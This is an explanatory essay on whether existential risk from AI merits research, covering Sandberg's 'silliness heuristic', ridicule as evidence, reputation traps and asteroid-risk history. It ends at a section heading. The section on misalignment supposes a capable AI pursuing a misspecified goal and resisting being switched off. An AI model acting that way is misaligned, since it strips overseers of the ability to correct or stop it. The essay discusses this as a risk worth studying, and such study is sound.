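# Should researchers study existential risks from autonomous machines, and how to tell whether such a question is silly

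## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Existential risk research is the study of dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its future. Its usual subjects are engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence, the last of which the press has joked about most. The field gained wide newspaper coverage through the University of Cambridge's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012), an announcement dated 25 November. The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software engineer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn wanted to set up a centre at Cambridge to study "extinction-level" risks from technology. A day later, Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, gave the initiative's name as the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk and listed the dangers it would consider, starting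 with robots that escape human control.

The project was still mostly a plan when it drew headlines about Terminators. In the forum thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which already worked on such questions, explained that the centre had founders but no employees, and that the founders were still raising seed money. Price was not asking for much either. The University of Cambridge quoted him as wanting to invest "a little of our intellectual resources" in making bad outcomes less likely.

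Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, answered the headlines in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* (2012), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He asked whether anyone should spend researcher time and grant money on analysing risks from autonomous machinery. A person can answer this budget question without knowing whether machines will ever destroy anybody.

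Sandberg compared how people respond to different risks. If a big asteroid might hit the Earth and experts gave very different estimates of the chance, most people would want to pay astronomers to work out who was right, even if the chance looked low. He thought most people would regard nuclear war and climate change as large, well-understood dangers, and would want researchers to work on solutions. Nearly everyone would refuse to spend even an hour studying the global risks from demon summoning. Sandberg suspected that many people put thinking machines in the same category as demons before checking whether any expert disagreed.

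### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 definition covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*). People can therefore live through an existential catastrophe, as *Existential Risk*, a page of questions and answers on the subject, states. The page adds that no existential catastrophe has ever happened, which makes it hard to estimate the probability of one by counting past cases.

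The bar for an existential risk is very high. One commenter in the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* thread recalled that Rees had offered bets on a biological catastrophe with about a million deaths. Such an event would be appalling but far short of existential. *Endgame Philosophy* attacks the definition because it puts mass suffering on a planetary scale into a lower class whenever humanity recovers. This is a fair complaint about what people ought to care about, but a weaker objection to using the definition in practice. A funder needs to know which claim an applicant is defending, because showing that something could kill a million people takes different evidence from showing that it could kill everyone.

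*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that both sides of the AI debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The paper reserves "existential" mainly for extinction, because most of the AI discussion is about extinction. That definition leaves out some serious proposals. An AI system could leave everyone alive but permanently remove all human say over the future, and most of what people hope for from the future could still be lost. The paper notes that the philosophical literature also counts permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopias as existential. This wider definition is better for a reviewer, provided that the reviewer asks each applicant which part of it the proposal concerns.

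### Autonomous machines and the two routes to catastrophe

Autonomous machines are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps without a person directing each step. For example, a program that is asked for the cheapest trip to Lisbon, and then searches, compares, fills in the forms and pays, is an autonomous machine, even though it has no body and may be no more intelligent than a human travel agent. A thermostat is not one, although it runs all winter without supervision, because it only gives one response to one reading. Self-Aware Systems' *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012) gives self-driving vehicles, rapid financial transactions and military drones as examples of technologies that would make "at least some" of their decisions autonomously. As "at least some" implies, autonomy comes in degrees, and it requires neither consciousness nor ill will.

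Writers on the subject usually describe two routes by which AI might lead to extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues set them out clearly.

One route is accident or misuse, in which somebody makes a mistake with a powerful system or uses one to do harm on purpose. Most of the worry here is about weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Urbina and colleagues, who used an AI system built for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. A similar approach might yield worse pathogens. Language models could also give expert knowledge to people who lack the training, while the cost of making DNA to order keeps falling, so a small group might manage what once took a state laboratory. These developments make a large disaster easier to imagine, but a further argument is needed to show that one could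 cause extinction, since a chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches. A pathogen that spreads by itself is a more plausible cause of extinction, which is presumably why so much of the discussion is about biology.

The other route is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. The usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. A capable system with a badly specified goal might do great harm by pursuing it just as literally, and might resist people who tried to switch it off, without hating anyone. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Price made a comparison with gorillas, which are dying out because humans run the environment to suit themselves, with hostility playing little part. Whether humans would end up in the gorillas' position depends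 on several premises about goals and power, each of which needs to be examined separately.

The two routes require different capabilities. A system that is good at one thing, such as designing molecules, is enough for misuse. The misalignment story typically assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do well across a wide range of tasks as people do, or superintelligence, which would outdo people. A reviewer who finds one route implausible has therefore not yet dealt with the other. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen says many people make this mistake when they doubt that a superintelligent system would go "rogue" and so wrongly dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that such systems would confer and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies.

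Applicants can make the same mistake in the other direction. The drug-design experiment is decent evidence about misuse, but it is not evidence that machines will acquire goals of their own. A proposal that opens with nerve agents and closes with runaway superintelligence uses the evidence for one risk to make the other seem plausible. Sandberg's question is mostly about misalignment because it concerns autonomous machinery, though an autonomous system can also cause an accident.

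### Believing, investigating and acting

Many people, when asked whether anyone should study the risk of extinction from AI, reply that they don't believe in it, which answers a different question. To believe a claim is to think it true, or at least likely. To think a claim worth investigating is to think that finding out would be worth the effort. To act on a claim is to do something about the danger itself, such as passing a law, holding back a product or building a rocket to deflect an asteroid. Paying for a study is also an action, but it costs little and doesn't commit anyone to acting on the danger itself. In Sandberg's asteroid example, an astronomer who expects the asteroid to miss can still apply for telescope time in good conscience.

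In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan similarly distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when it has solved more of the important problems than its rivals have. They often start working on it while it still does worse than the established view, because it is making progress quickly and looks promising. Laudan's examples include Galileo's physics, which at first could explain much less than Aristotle's, and John Dalton's atomic theory, which interested chemists in the early nineteenth century more for its promise than for its results. If scientists had waited to believe these theories before working on them, nobody would have produced the evidence that later justified the belief.

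So a claim can merit study even if it is probably false. Laudan's argument supports no more than that. He judged whether a theory was worth pursuing by its rate of progress at solving problems, and a critic could say that speculation about extinction from AI had little such progress to show in 2012. The case for studying an existential risk depends on the size of the harm, which Laudan's argument did not need. Price later summarized this in *Big bang, low bar* (2023) as the principle that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. Some claims still fall below that bar, presumably including the one about demons.

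People mix up these attitudes in practice. In an April 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that putting all the focus on it draws attention away from what matters now. Her first remark is about belief and gives only modest support to her second, which is about priorities. A very unlikely disaster may deserve some work, and a likely one may deserve none if nothing can be done about it. Mitchell would have a good point against someone who wanted all the focus on extinction, but Price was asking for only a little of it.

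The separation is not complete, though. Price also said, in the University of Cambridge announcement, that he hoped Cambridge would give these issues "prominence and academic respectability". People take a centre at a famous university as a sign that experts think the idea has merit, even before the centre has published anything. Funding a study can therefore shift public belief without any findings to support the shift. A funder should weigh this drawback along with the salaries. But it isn't a reason to fund only research into claims that people already believe, because that would rule out research into anything uncertain.

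### The two ways a funder can be wrong

A funder who turns down a study of a risk that is real commits a *wrongful dismissal*. A householder does the same on smelling gas, blaming the drains and going to bed, when the boiler is in fact leaking. A funder who pays for research on a risk that is not real commits a *wasted study*. The everyday version is the driver who pays a mechanic for half a day's work on a worrying rattle, which turns out to be a coin in the door pocket. (Readers of Sandberg's post should note that he calls wrongful dismissals "false positives", because he is counting the times when the label "silly" goes onto something that does not deserve it. In the usual language of risk they are false negatives.)

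No funder can eliminate both errors, because reducing one means accepting more of the other. Suppose a doctor sees patients with a kind of lump that proves malignant one time in twenty. Any one of these patients probably doesn't have cancer, but the doctor orders a biopsy anyway, and nineteen times out of twenty it finds no cancer. By the definition above, those nineteen biopsies are wasted studies, yet hardly anyone would call the doctor wasteful. So a funder can't judge a past grant only by whether the risk turned out to be real.

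The comparison with a biopsy makes the case for research look stronger than it is in one respect, because a biopsy gives a fairly clear answer within days. A study of machines that do not exist yet may give no clear answer, and then the money spent on it achieves very little even if the danger is real.

The two errors also differ in their consequences. After a wasted study, the funder has lost some money and some years of researchers' time, but can do better next year. A wrongful dismissal that ends in extinction can't be corrected. This asymmetry is the main argument for funding research on existential risks, but it also makes sceptics suspicious, with some reason. Anyone can add extinction to any story, even one about demons, and claim the same asymmetry, so the stakes alone cannot decide which stories get funded.

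By 2026 the argument has largely shifted from whether anyone should do this work to how much of it to do and who should pay for it. The Cambridge centre exists, and the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price* lists support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for Price's work there. Journals also publish scrutiny of the whole idea, and *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), for example, reviews its unstated assumptions. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) uses the idea of a "pool of worry", from which glamorous dangers can draw, leaving less for duller ones.

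### The questions in order

Sandberg concluded that the effort spent checking a claim should be in proportion to how likely it seems beforehand, how important it would be if true, and how much later effort the check could save. To use this rule on an application, a reviewer must set aside any urge to laugh and break the rule into separate questions. The questions below are ordered so that a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

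1. What exactly does the applicant claim could happen, by which route, and is there a mechanism that would get from here to there?
2. How probable is it, and how likely is it that the reasoning behind that estimate is itself mistaken?
3. Is the probability so small that a sensible person would leave the possibility out of the decision, whatever the stakes?
4. What could research find out, and would anybody do anything differently as a result?
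5. What else could the same money and the same researchers do, and how large a grant does the answer justify?

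## How dismissal by ridicule works and how much it tells you

Sandberg's term *silliness heuristic* describes a mental shortcut in which people dismiss a claim for its surface features before examining its content. Someone using it reads a headline, thinks "oh, that's just silly" and turns the page without asking whether the headline is true. In his Practical Ethics post, Sandberg sorted silliness into four kinds. People laugh in much the same way at all of them, but only some of their reasons for laughing would justify turning down a grant application.

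### Four kinds of silliness

A claim is *epistemically silly* when people doubt its truth because it looks like nonsense, offends common sense, seems wildly improbable or lacks credible experts and evidence. For instance, someone hears that an AI system might resist being switched off and replies that a computer can't want anything. These reasons would be excellent grounds for rejecting a claim if people had worked them out, but Sandberg complained that they rarely do. They compare the claim with things they have already seen, and they mention the lack of experts mainly to end the conversation.

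A question has *practical silliness* for someone if the answer wouldn't change what they do. A dentist can reasonably ignore questions about superintelligence this afternoon, because the answers won't affect the day's appointments. A funder doesn't have that excuse, because deciding what to do about such claims is part of a funder's job. But if nobody would act differently after reading a proposed study's results, the funder has a good reason to refuse it.

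*Social silliness* comes from who else is interested in a subject. A young computer scientist may avoid the subject because her colleagues associate it with science-fiction fans and she doesn't want to be associated with it. Sandberg said that social silliness is not a valid reason for rejecting a risk. That seems right, since the danger doesn't depend on who else is worried about it.

*Political silliness* is about what a community will tolerate. An official might refuse to hear that the AI industry could be dangerous because they believe no government would ever restrain such a profitable industry. They may well be right about governments, which would be a reason to doubt that a study would lead to new laws, but this has no bearing on whether the machines are safe.

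One reader of Sandberg's post asked whether he was just describing the *absurdity heuristic*, the habit of judging a claim false because it is unlike anything in one's experience. A reply explained that the absurdity heuristic covers only very untypical claims, which mostly means the epistemic kind of silliness. The difference matters when trying to change someone's mind. Watching a machine disobey may persuade someone who finds the idea absurd to reconsider, but it probably won't persuade someone who is afraid of looking foolish, because that fear doesn't depend on the evidence. The same reply conceded that the silliness heuristic might really be several heuristics that produce the same response. Sandberg ran no experiments on this, so his four kinds are better used as a checklist of reasons than cited as a finding of psychology.

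### How the Terminator headlines fed it

Silliness spreads by association. Sandberg compared it to disgust: once people find one thing silly, they find whatever they link to it silly too, and then whatever they link to that. For example, robots were only one of the dangers on the Cambridge project's list, but newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads and wrote about a "Terminator centre". A pandemic specialist who joined the project would have been associated with that image too.

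Sandberg described how this happens in four steps. Journalists look for stories with a strong contrast, such as a staid old university contemplating killer robots. They then illustrate the story with a familiar image, which for automation gone wrong is the Terminator, even if the researchers have clearly explained that they mean something else. Other journalists copy the story or comment on it, and distort it a little more each time. Finally, the public, including the next journalist, gets its idea of the subject from these pictures, and the cycle starts again. Nobody in the chain has to be lying or even careless, and an editor doesn't mind if readers find the story silly so long as they read it.

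The image misleads people about the danger as well as about the researchers. *Terminator* leaves survivors who fight back, because a film needs a fight that either side might win. *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of an e-book that argues for taking the danger seriously, says that a superintelligence with reason to remove humans would have quicker methods than sending out humanoid robots, such as a designed virus. According to the chapter, the mistake comes from the *availability heuristic*, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily they can recall examples. In a 1978 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease did. Disease killed sixteen times as many, but accidents are more vivid. People have met superhuman machines only in films, so those are the examples they recall. Readers are right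 to reject the plot of *Terminator*, but doing so does not mean they have considered anything that the Cambridge founders proposed.

### Why people need a quick filter

Everyone needs some shortcut like this. A programme officer who carefully considered every strange claim would never get to the ordinary ones, and even deciding whether to read an argument properly takes time. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, defends such shortcuts for busy people in machine learning ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Its author wants them to consider the danger, but admits that people who warn of it can at first seem no more credible than people who believe in a flat Earth.

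Many of the rules of thumb behind such a first impression are sound. One commenter on the post, who already knew the arguments well, named six that still made the commenter distinctly more sceptical. Predictions of technological doom had usually been wrong, nobody had given a concrete account of how the harm would come about, and nobody could test the idea. The idea was also extreme, had little support from experience with existing AI systems, and concerned something too far off for anyone to do useful work on it. A reviewer can check each of these objections, which makes them far more useful than ridicule. Some of them also go out of date. Experience with existing systems changes as the systems change, so a reviewer can't repeat a five-year-old version of that objection without checking it again.

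The post says that researchers should not refuse to consider the risk when someone they respect presents a well-made case, but leaves open whether they owe it any consideration after seeing only a few headlines about Elon Musk. That seems about right for funders too. A reviewer with a forty-page application has more to go on than a headline, and can't use lack of time as an excuse for not looking at the case.

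### What laughter is worth as evidence

Laughter at a claim carries some information about whether it is true. How much depends on how often people laugh at false claims compared with true ones. The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any numbers.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 strange claims about risk is true, and that people laugh at 95% of the false ones and 70% of the true ones, which sound nearly as strange. Out of a million such claims, people would laugh at 949,050 of the 999,000 false ones and 700 of the 1,000 true ones. About 1 in 1,360 of the claims they laughed at would be true. Someone who thought a claim had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true should therefore think it only slightly less likely after hearing people laugh at it.

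If people instead laugh at only 5% of the true claims, just 50 of the mocked claims are true, and the chance that a mocked claim is true falls to about 1 in 19,000. They laugh at as many false claims as before, so their laughter is stronger evidence that a claim is false only because they so rarely laugh at true ones.

| Invented numbers, for a million strange claims | People laugh at 70% of true claims | People laugh at 5% of true claims |
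|---|---|---|
| False claims they laugh at | 949,050 | 949,050 |
| True claims they laugh at | 700 | 50 |
| Chance that a mocked claim is true | about 1 in 1,360 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Chance that an unmocked claim is true | about 1 in 168 | about 1 in 54 |

Let p be the share of claims that are true, t the share of true claims that people mock, and f the share of false claims that they mock. The chance that a mocked claim is true is then pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). If t and f are equal, this chance is p, so knowing that people mock a claim doesn't change how likely it is to be true.

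Which column applies depends on whether the people laughing have experience with the subject. A heating engineer who laughs at a boiler that runs without fuel belongs in the right-hand column. The engineer's ridicule is good evidence because someone who has worked on hundreds of boilers has had plenty of chances to learn which odd stories about them turn out to be true. Nobody has had the same practice with threats that have never occurred, so ridicule of them is hardly any evidence. People laugh at such a threat mostly because it is new and strange, and a real one would be new and strange too. This is why Sandberg thought it overconfident to reject risks from future technology out of hand.

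A historical figure would be better than the invented 70%, but the record is biased in both directions. A commenter on Sandberg's post remarked that when a "silly" risk comes true, people relabel it a black swan and never admit to having laughed. People do remember the mocked scientists who were right. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who won a Nobel prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but he concedes that history has far more examples of fringe proposals that later work never vindicated. So an applicant gains nothing by pointing out that people laughed at Marshall and Warren too. In both columns of the table, a claim is less likely to be true if people laugh at it.

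Laughter from many people isn't necessarily stronger evidence against a claim than laughter from a few. If ten people from the left-hand column each laughed at a claim independently, its chance of being true would fall to about 1 in 21,000, and their combined laughter would be as strong evidence as one heating engineer's. Ten newspapers that copied the Terminator joke from each other didn't judge the claim independently, so their headlines together count for little more than one laugh.

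### What ridicule costs the people who study a mocked subject

Ridicule may be weak evidence about whether an unfamiliar risk is real, but it strongly affects who is willing to study that risk. Asteroid researchers called this problem the "giggle factor", and Price calls it a *reputation trap*. Researchers avoid the subject for fear of damaging their reputations, and those already associated with it can't argue their way out, because their bad reputation discredits whatever they argue.

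Price's example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had detected far more heat than chemistry could explain in an experiment at about room temperature, and attributed it to nuclear reactions. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed, and the field soon became a byword for bad science. Price objects that scientists now reason in a circle. They ignore new results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because attempts to repeat the experiment failed decades ago. He doesn't claim that Fleischmann and Pons were right. He reports that a plasma physics journal declined to send one paper on cold fusion out for review. When an editor proposed Price's essay about this pattern of dismissal for an anthology of Australian science writing, a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

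Journals also decline to review papers because they are bad, and a committee may veto an essay because it thinks the essay is mistaken. Price's own record as a judge of cold fusion is not encouraging either. He bet a physicist friend a dinner on Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, and in 2015 he thought his chances of winning were improving. By the end of 2017, after a lawsuit between Rossi and his backers and a demonstration in Stockholm, Price was no longer confident that Rossi had anything real. Anyone who had laughed at Rossi's claim in 2011 and ignored it afterwards would have saved a lot of reading.

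Price replies that we would lose little by studying cold fusion in vain, but could lose a new source of clean energy by wrongly dismissing it. That argument justifies a second look by a few clever people, which is what he wanted. He admits that reputation traps keep ordinary science stable, and that he isn't sure how to weaken them without letting in every crank. When a field has few respected names, a reviewer can at least ask whether respected people examined the subject and left, or never examined it.

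AI researchers faced a milder version of the trap. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 *New Scientist* comment piece, David Krueger recalls that he knew the arguments for extinction risk before 2012 but assumed researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that their main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, so researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers took them for ignorant people who had watched too much science fiction. In Krueger's experience, many of those researchers didn't know the arguments they were rejecting.

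If he is right, experts' silence was much weaker evidence than it looked, since each could have taken the others' silence as a sign that somebody had checked. One commenter on the *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* post suggested a less flattering motive. If AI could kill everyone, an AI researcher's work is making the world worse, and dismissing the argument is an easy way to keep feeling like a good person. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is backed by a survey. Krueger is also a committed advocate. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he believes human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Someone with that view will naturally look for cultural reasons why his colleagues disagree, but some of them may have better reasons for disagreeing.

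Critics can also ridicule the grant itself. From 1975 to 1988 William Proxmire, a United States senator from Wisconsin, gave out Golden Fleece awards for public spending he considered wasteful. The first went to the National Science Foundation for funding research on why people fall in love. Another went to NASA in 1978 for its plan to search for radio signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, and in 1981 Proxmire persuaded Congress to cut off the money. The astronomer Carl Sagan talked him out of his opposition, and Congress restored the funding the following year. Ronald Hutchinson, a behavioural scientist whose work on aggression included measuring how monkeys clench their jaws, sued Proxmire for defamation. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a senator's constitutional immunity did not cover his newsletters and press releases, and the case ended in a settlement.

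Proxmire's question was fair, since taxpayers are entitled to know what they get for their money. But a press release can make a study look ridiculous by mentioning little more than its subject, which tells you almost nothing about the quality of the work. An official who has seen one of these awards has an obvious reason to refuse the next application with a funny title, even without thinking the project worthless or considering its merits at all. The applicant will probably never find out why.

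### When films make a threat too interesting

Agar and Vilaça think the films can also make people take machine takeover too seriously, not only too lightly. They call takeover by a superintelligence a *charismatic* threat, borrowing the term from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers credit them with superhuman powers. Conservationists have a similar problem, because people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, likewise gets attention that climate change does not.

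Agar and Vilaça show what is wrong with this by distinguishing two kinds of cause that can make people more or less worried about a threat. An *intrinsic* cause is new evidence about the threat, and an *extrinsic* cause is anything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus brings down civilisation, was an extrinsic cause because it made people wonder about fungal pandemics without giving them any evidence that the fungus could infect humans. A paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause, and a good reason to worry more.

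The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much about AI. Showing that would require an estimate of how much worry the threat deserves, which Agar and Vilaça expressly don't offer. They even accept that ChatGPT's achievements were an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more. Bad reasons can also bring people closer to the right level of worry. Agar and Vilaça mention that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about an impossibly sudden ice age, may have done this for climate change.

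Their test also applies to ridicule. A joke about Terminators contains no evidence about AI, so it is an extrinsic cause of worrying less, just as the film is an extrinsic cause of worrying more. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. The film can thrill an audience with killer robots and also make that audience less willing to fund research on them. A reviewer drawn to a proposal because it sounds momentous should be as suspicious of that attraction as of the urge to laugh.

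### From jokes to respectability

In February 2012, months before the Terminator headlines, Tallinn gave a public lecture in Cambridge on the risks of AI. *Calling Attention to Elephants* (Price, 2024) reports that some of the hosts worried his topic was too "way out" for their series of distinguished lectures, though Alan Turing had spoken publicly about the idea in the early 1950s. When Price remarked to Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey", Rees answered that this was why the project mattered. They planned to use Cambridge's good name and their own to offset that impression while researchers found out which neglected risks deserved attention.

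After Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, people still argued about whether the subject was respectable, but they now used surveys to support their case. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained about the press coverage and polled other researchers to show that experts did not share Bostrom's concern. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not addressed the reason for the book's influence.

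The best-known laugh came at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023. A reporter mentioned an expert's warning that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, would agree that this did not sound good. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records laughter in the room and then her own, followed by a remark on the reporter's delivery. He then asked whether the idea, which he said sounded crazy, really was crazy. She didn't laugh at this question. She spoke of "a comprehensive process" and, a moment later, said that the administration was taking the matter very seriously.

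Asher (2023) reported the exchange in the *Independent* under the headline *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...*. Krueger then wrote that Jean-Pierre had been unable to suppress her laughter at the question whether the worry was "crazy", but she had laughed at a different question. Krueger wanted the subject taken seriously, yet this small slip is the kind of distortion that Sandberg described in 2012. It is unclear from the transcript whether Jean-Pierre was laughing at the danger or at Doocy's comic timing.

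That summer, according to Price, the question was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street. The Logic's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* counts Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the most prominent figures in AI, among those who pushed back against the extinction scenario. But they were now arguing about the idea in public, whereas the earlier worry had been that it might spoil a lecture series. By the time of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, nobody could dismiss the subject by pointing to the people associated with it.

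This rise does not prove that the worry was right, though, as the example of cold fusion shows. Google funded a research programme on it, which the participants announced in *Nature* in 2019. Price describes the scientific results as mainly negative, although they suggested some further work. Even so, the field's reputation immediately improved a great deal. Major laboratories could now say openly that they worked on it, two large European projects cited Google's interest in their first public statements, and an American government agency awarded $10 million to several teams. The field became more respectable mostly because a respectable company had looked at it, and the same sort of reasoning from reputation had previously kept researchers away.

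Reputations can also serve somebody's interests. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of AI doomsday encourages investment in technology firms and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. It quoted the institute's director, Amba Kak, who said that letters by industry leaders set limits on who counts as an expert. Price thought the editorial irresponsible because *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out the danger. Both criticisms can be correct, since an executive may sign a letter because of knowledge or commercial interest, and a famous journal may disapprove without any special knowledge.

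As the bottom row of the invented table shows, claims that escape ridicule are more likely to be true than mocked ones, but even in the better case only about 1 in 54 is true. Krueger's mistake in 2012 was to assume that his seniors must have good reasons for not worrying. A student today could just as easily make the same mistake by assuming that the people who sign letters must have good reasons for worrying. In both cases it makes sense to find out what the reasons are.

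### How to present the work

Sandberg discussed four ways of presenting research so that people don't laugh at it, and found a problem with each. The first is to be boring, and he proposed the title "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" as an example. No newspaper would cover it, but decision-makers and grant bodies might not care about it either.

The second way is to talk only to important people. Sandberg didn't expect this to work, because education and status don't protect people from the silliness heuristic. He thought important people are often more susceptible than others to its social and political forms, presumably because they have more standing to lose.

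A researcher can also play down everything that might sound radical. This removes the surprising parts of the work, which are usually the reason for doing high-impact research. Sandberg predicted that people who do this soon spend much of their effort trying to silence colleagues who mention the radical parts, or explaining that those colleagues don't do proper research. He didn't mention a further problem, which affects grant applications. If an applicant believes that a system might escape human control but writes only about software reliability, reviewers will assess a proposal about software reliability, and may fund it without anyone having judged the claim that motivated it.

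Sandberg preferred the fourth way, which is to build up slowly. The researcher first shows sensible views and good habits of reasoning, then leads the audience from one reasonable statement to the next until they reach a conclusion they would once have laughed at. Price remembers similar advice from Peter Ho, of Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, who told a Cambridge audience to go in small steps and never give listeners more than they could digest at one sitting. Sandberg's approach doesn't fit into a news item, and he warned that in many cases it might take a lifetime or more.

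In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States to learn which would make people likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

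Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. This counts against the idea that Skynet's appeal makes people worry too much, and suggests that a threat can fascinate people in films without persuading them to sign anything.

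The result is less damning than it sounds. A forced choice shows only which messages people preferred to the others, so the theme in last place may still have moved some people. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single badly received one, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for existential risk by people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare it with. But they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

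Their advice is to campaign on harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs, and to press for general measures, such as independent audits, that would also help against catastrophe. That might be good politics, but it is poor advice for a grant application. In the test, members of the public chose between slogans, while a reviewer has to judge the quality of a particular piece of research. Someone who wants to study extinction shouldn't present the proposal as a study of unemployment just because unemployment polls better.

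A written application is one of the few places where Sandberg's slow method is practical, since the reviewer has agreed to read to the end. But the method can lead readers by small steps to a false conclusion just as well as to a true one, and readers who agreed with every step may not notice where the argument went wrong. The applicant can guard against this by stating the strange conclusion on the first page and numbering the steps that lead to it, so that a reviewer can say which step they reject.

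## What happened when earlier far-fetched threats were studied

Several dangers before machine takeover also sounded like film plots when somebody proposed studying them. Researchers finished studying them long ago, so we can compare how people reacted with what the research found. Asteroid impacts have the fullest record, partly because Chapman, an astronomer who took part in many of the events, described them in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998).

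### Forty years of warnings about asteroids

In 1932 astronomers found the first asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's. Nine years later Fletcher Watson, an astronomer at Harvard, wrote about the danger of one a few miles wide hitting us. Ralph Baldwin raised the same danger in 1949 and Ernst Öpik in 1957. They already understood that such an impact would be enormous and very rare. In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out how to stop the asteroid Icarus if it were heading for the Earth, but neither their study nor the earlier warnings led to any action. Hardly anyone outside a small group of scientists noticed this work, and there is little sign that anyone laughed at it.

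Space exploration then provided better evidence. Spacecraft photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and the Apollo astronauts brought back rocks that scientists used to date parts of the Moon's surface. Scientists could count the craters on a surface of known age and work out how often objects hit it. In 1980 Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported a layer of the metal iridium in rocks at Gubbio in Italy. They argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had struck Earth 65 million years ago and caused the extinctions that wiped out the last dinosaurs.

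Chapman knows of no evidence that this paper led NASA to worry about the next impact. NASA's outside advisers suggested the subject at a retreat in June 1980, and the agency held a workshop on it at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. Chapman and Morrison report in *Risk to Civilization* that some of the participants tentatively put the yearly chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000. They call the estimate extremely uncertain.

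The participants wrote a 90-page draft report, which NASA never released. Some people suspected that the agency had suppressed it because it discussed firing nuclear explosives at asteroids. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded instead that the chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

The subject met some resistance from other scientists. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, proposed a talk on the present danger for a conference about impacts and extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the dinosaurs, and conceded only a poster. The journal *Science* later declined to send the pair's paper on the risk out for review, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

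### The giggle factor in Washington

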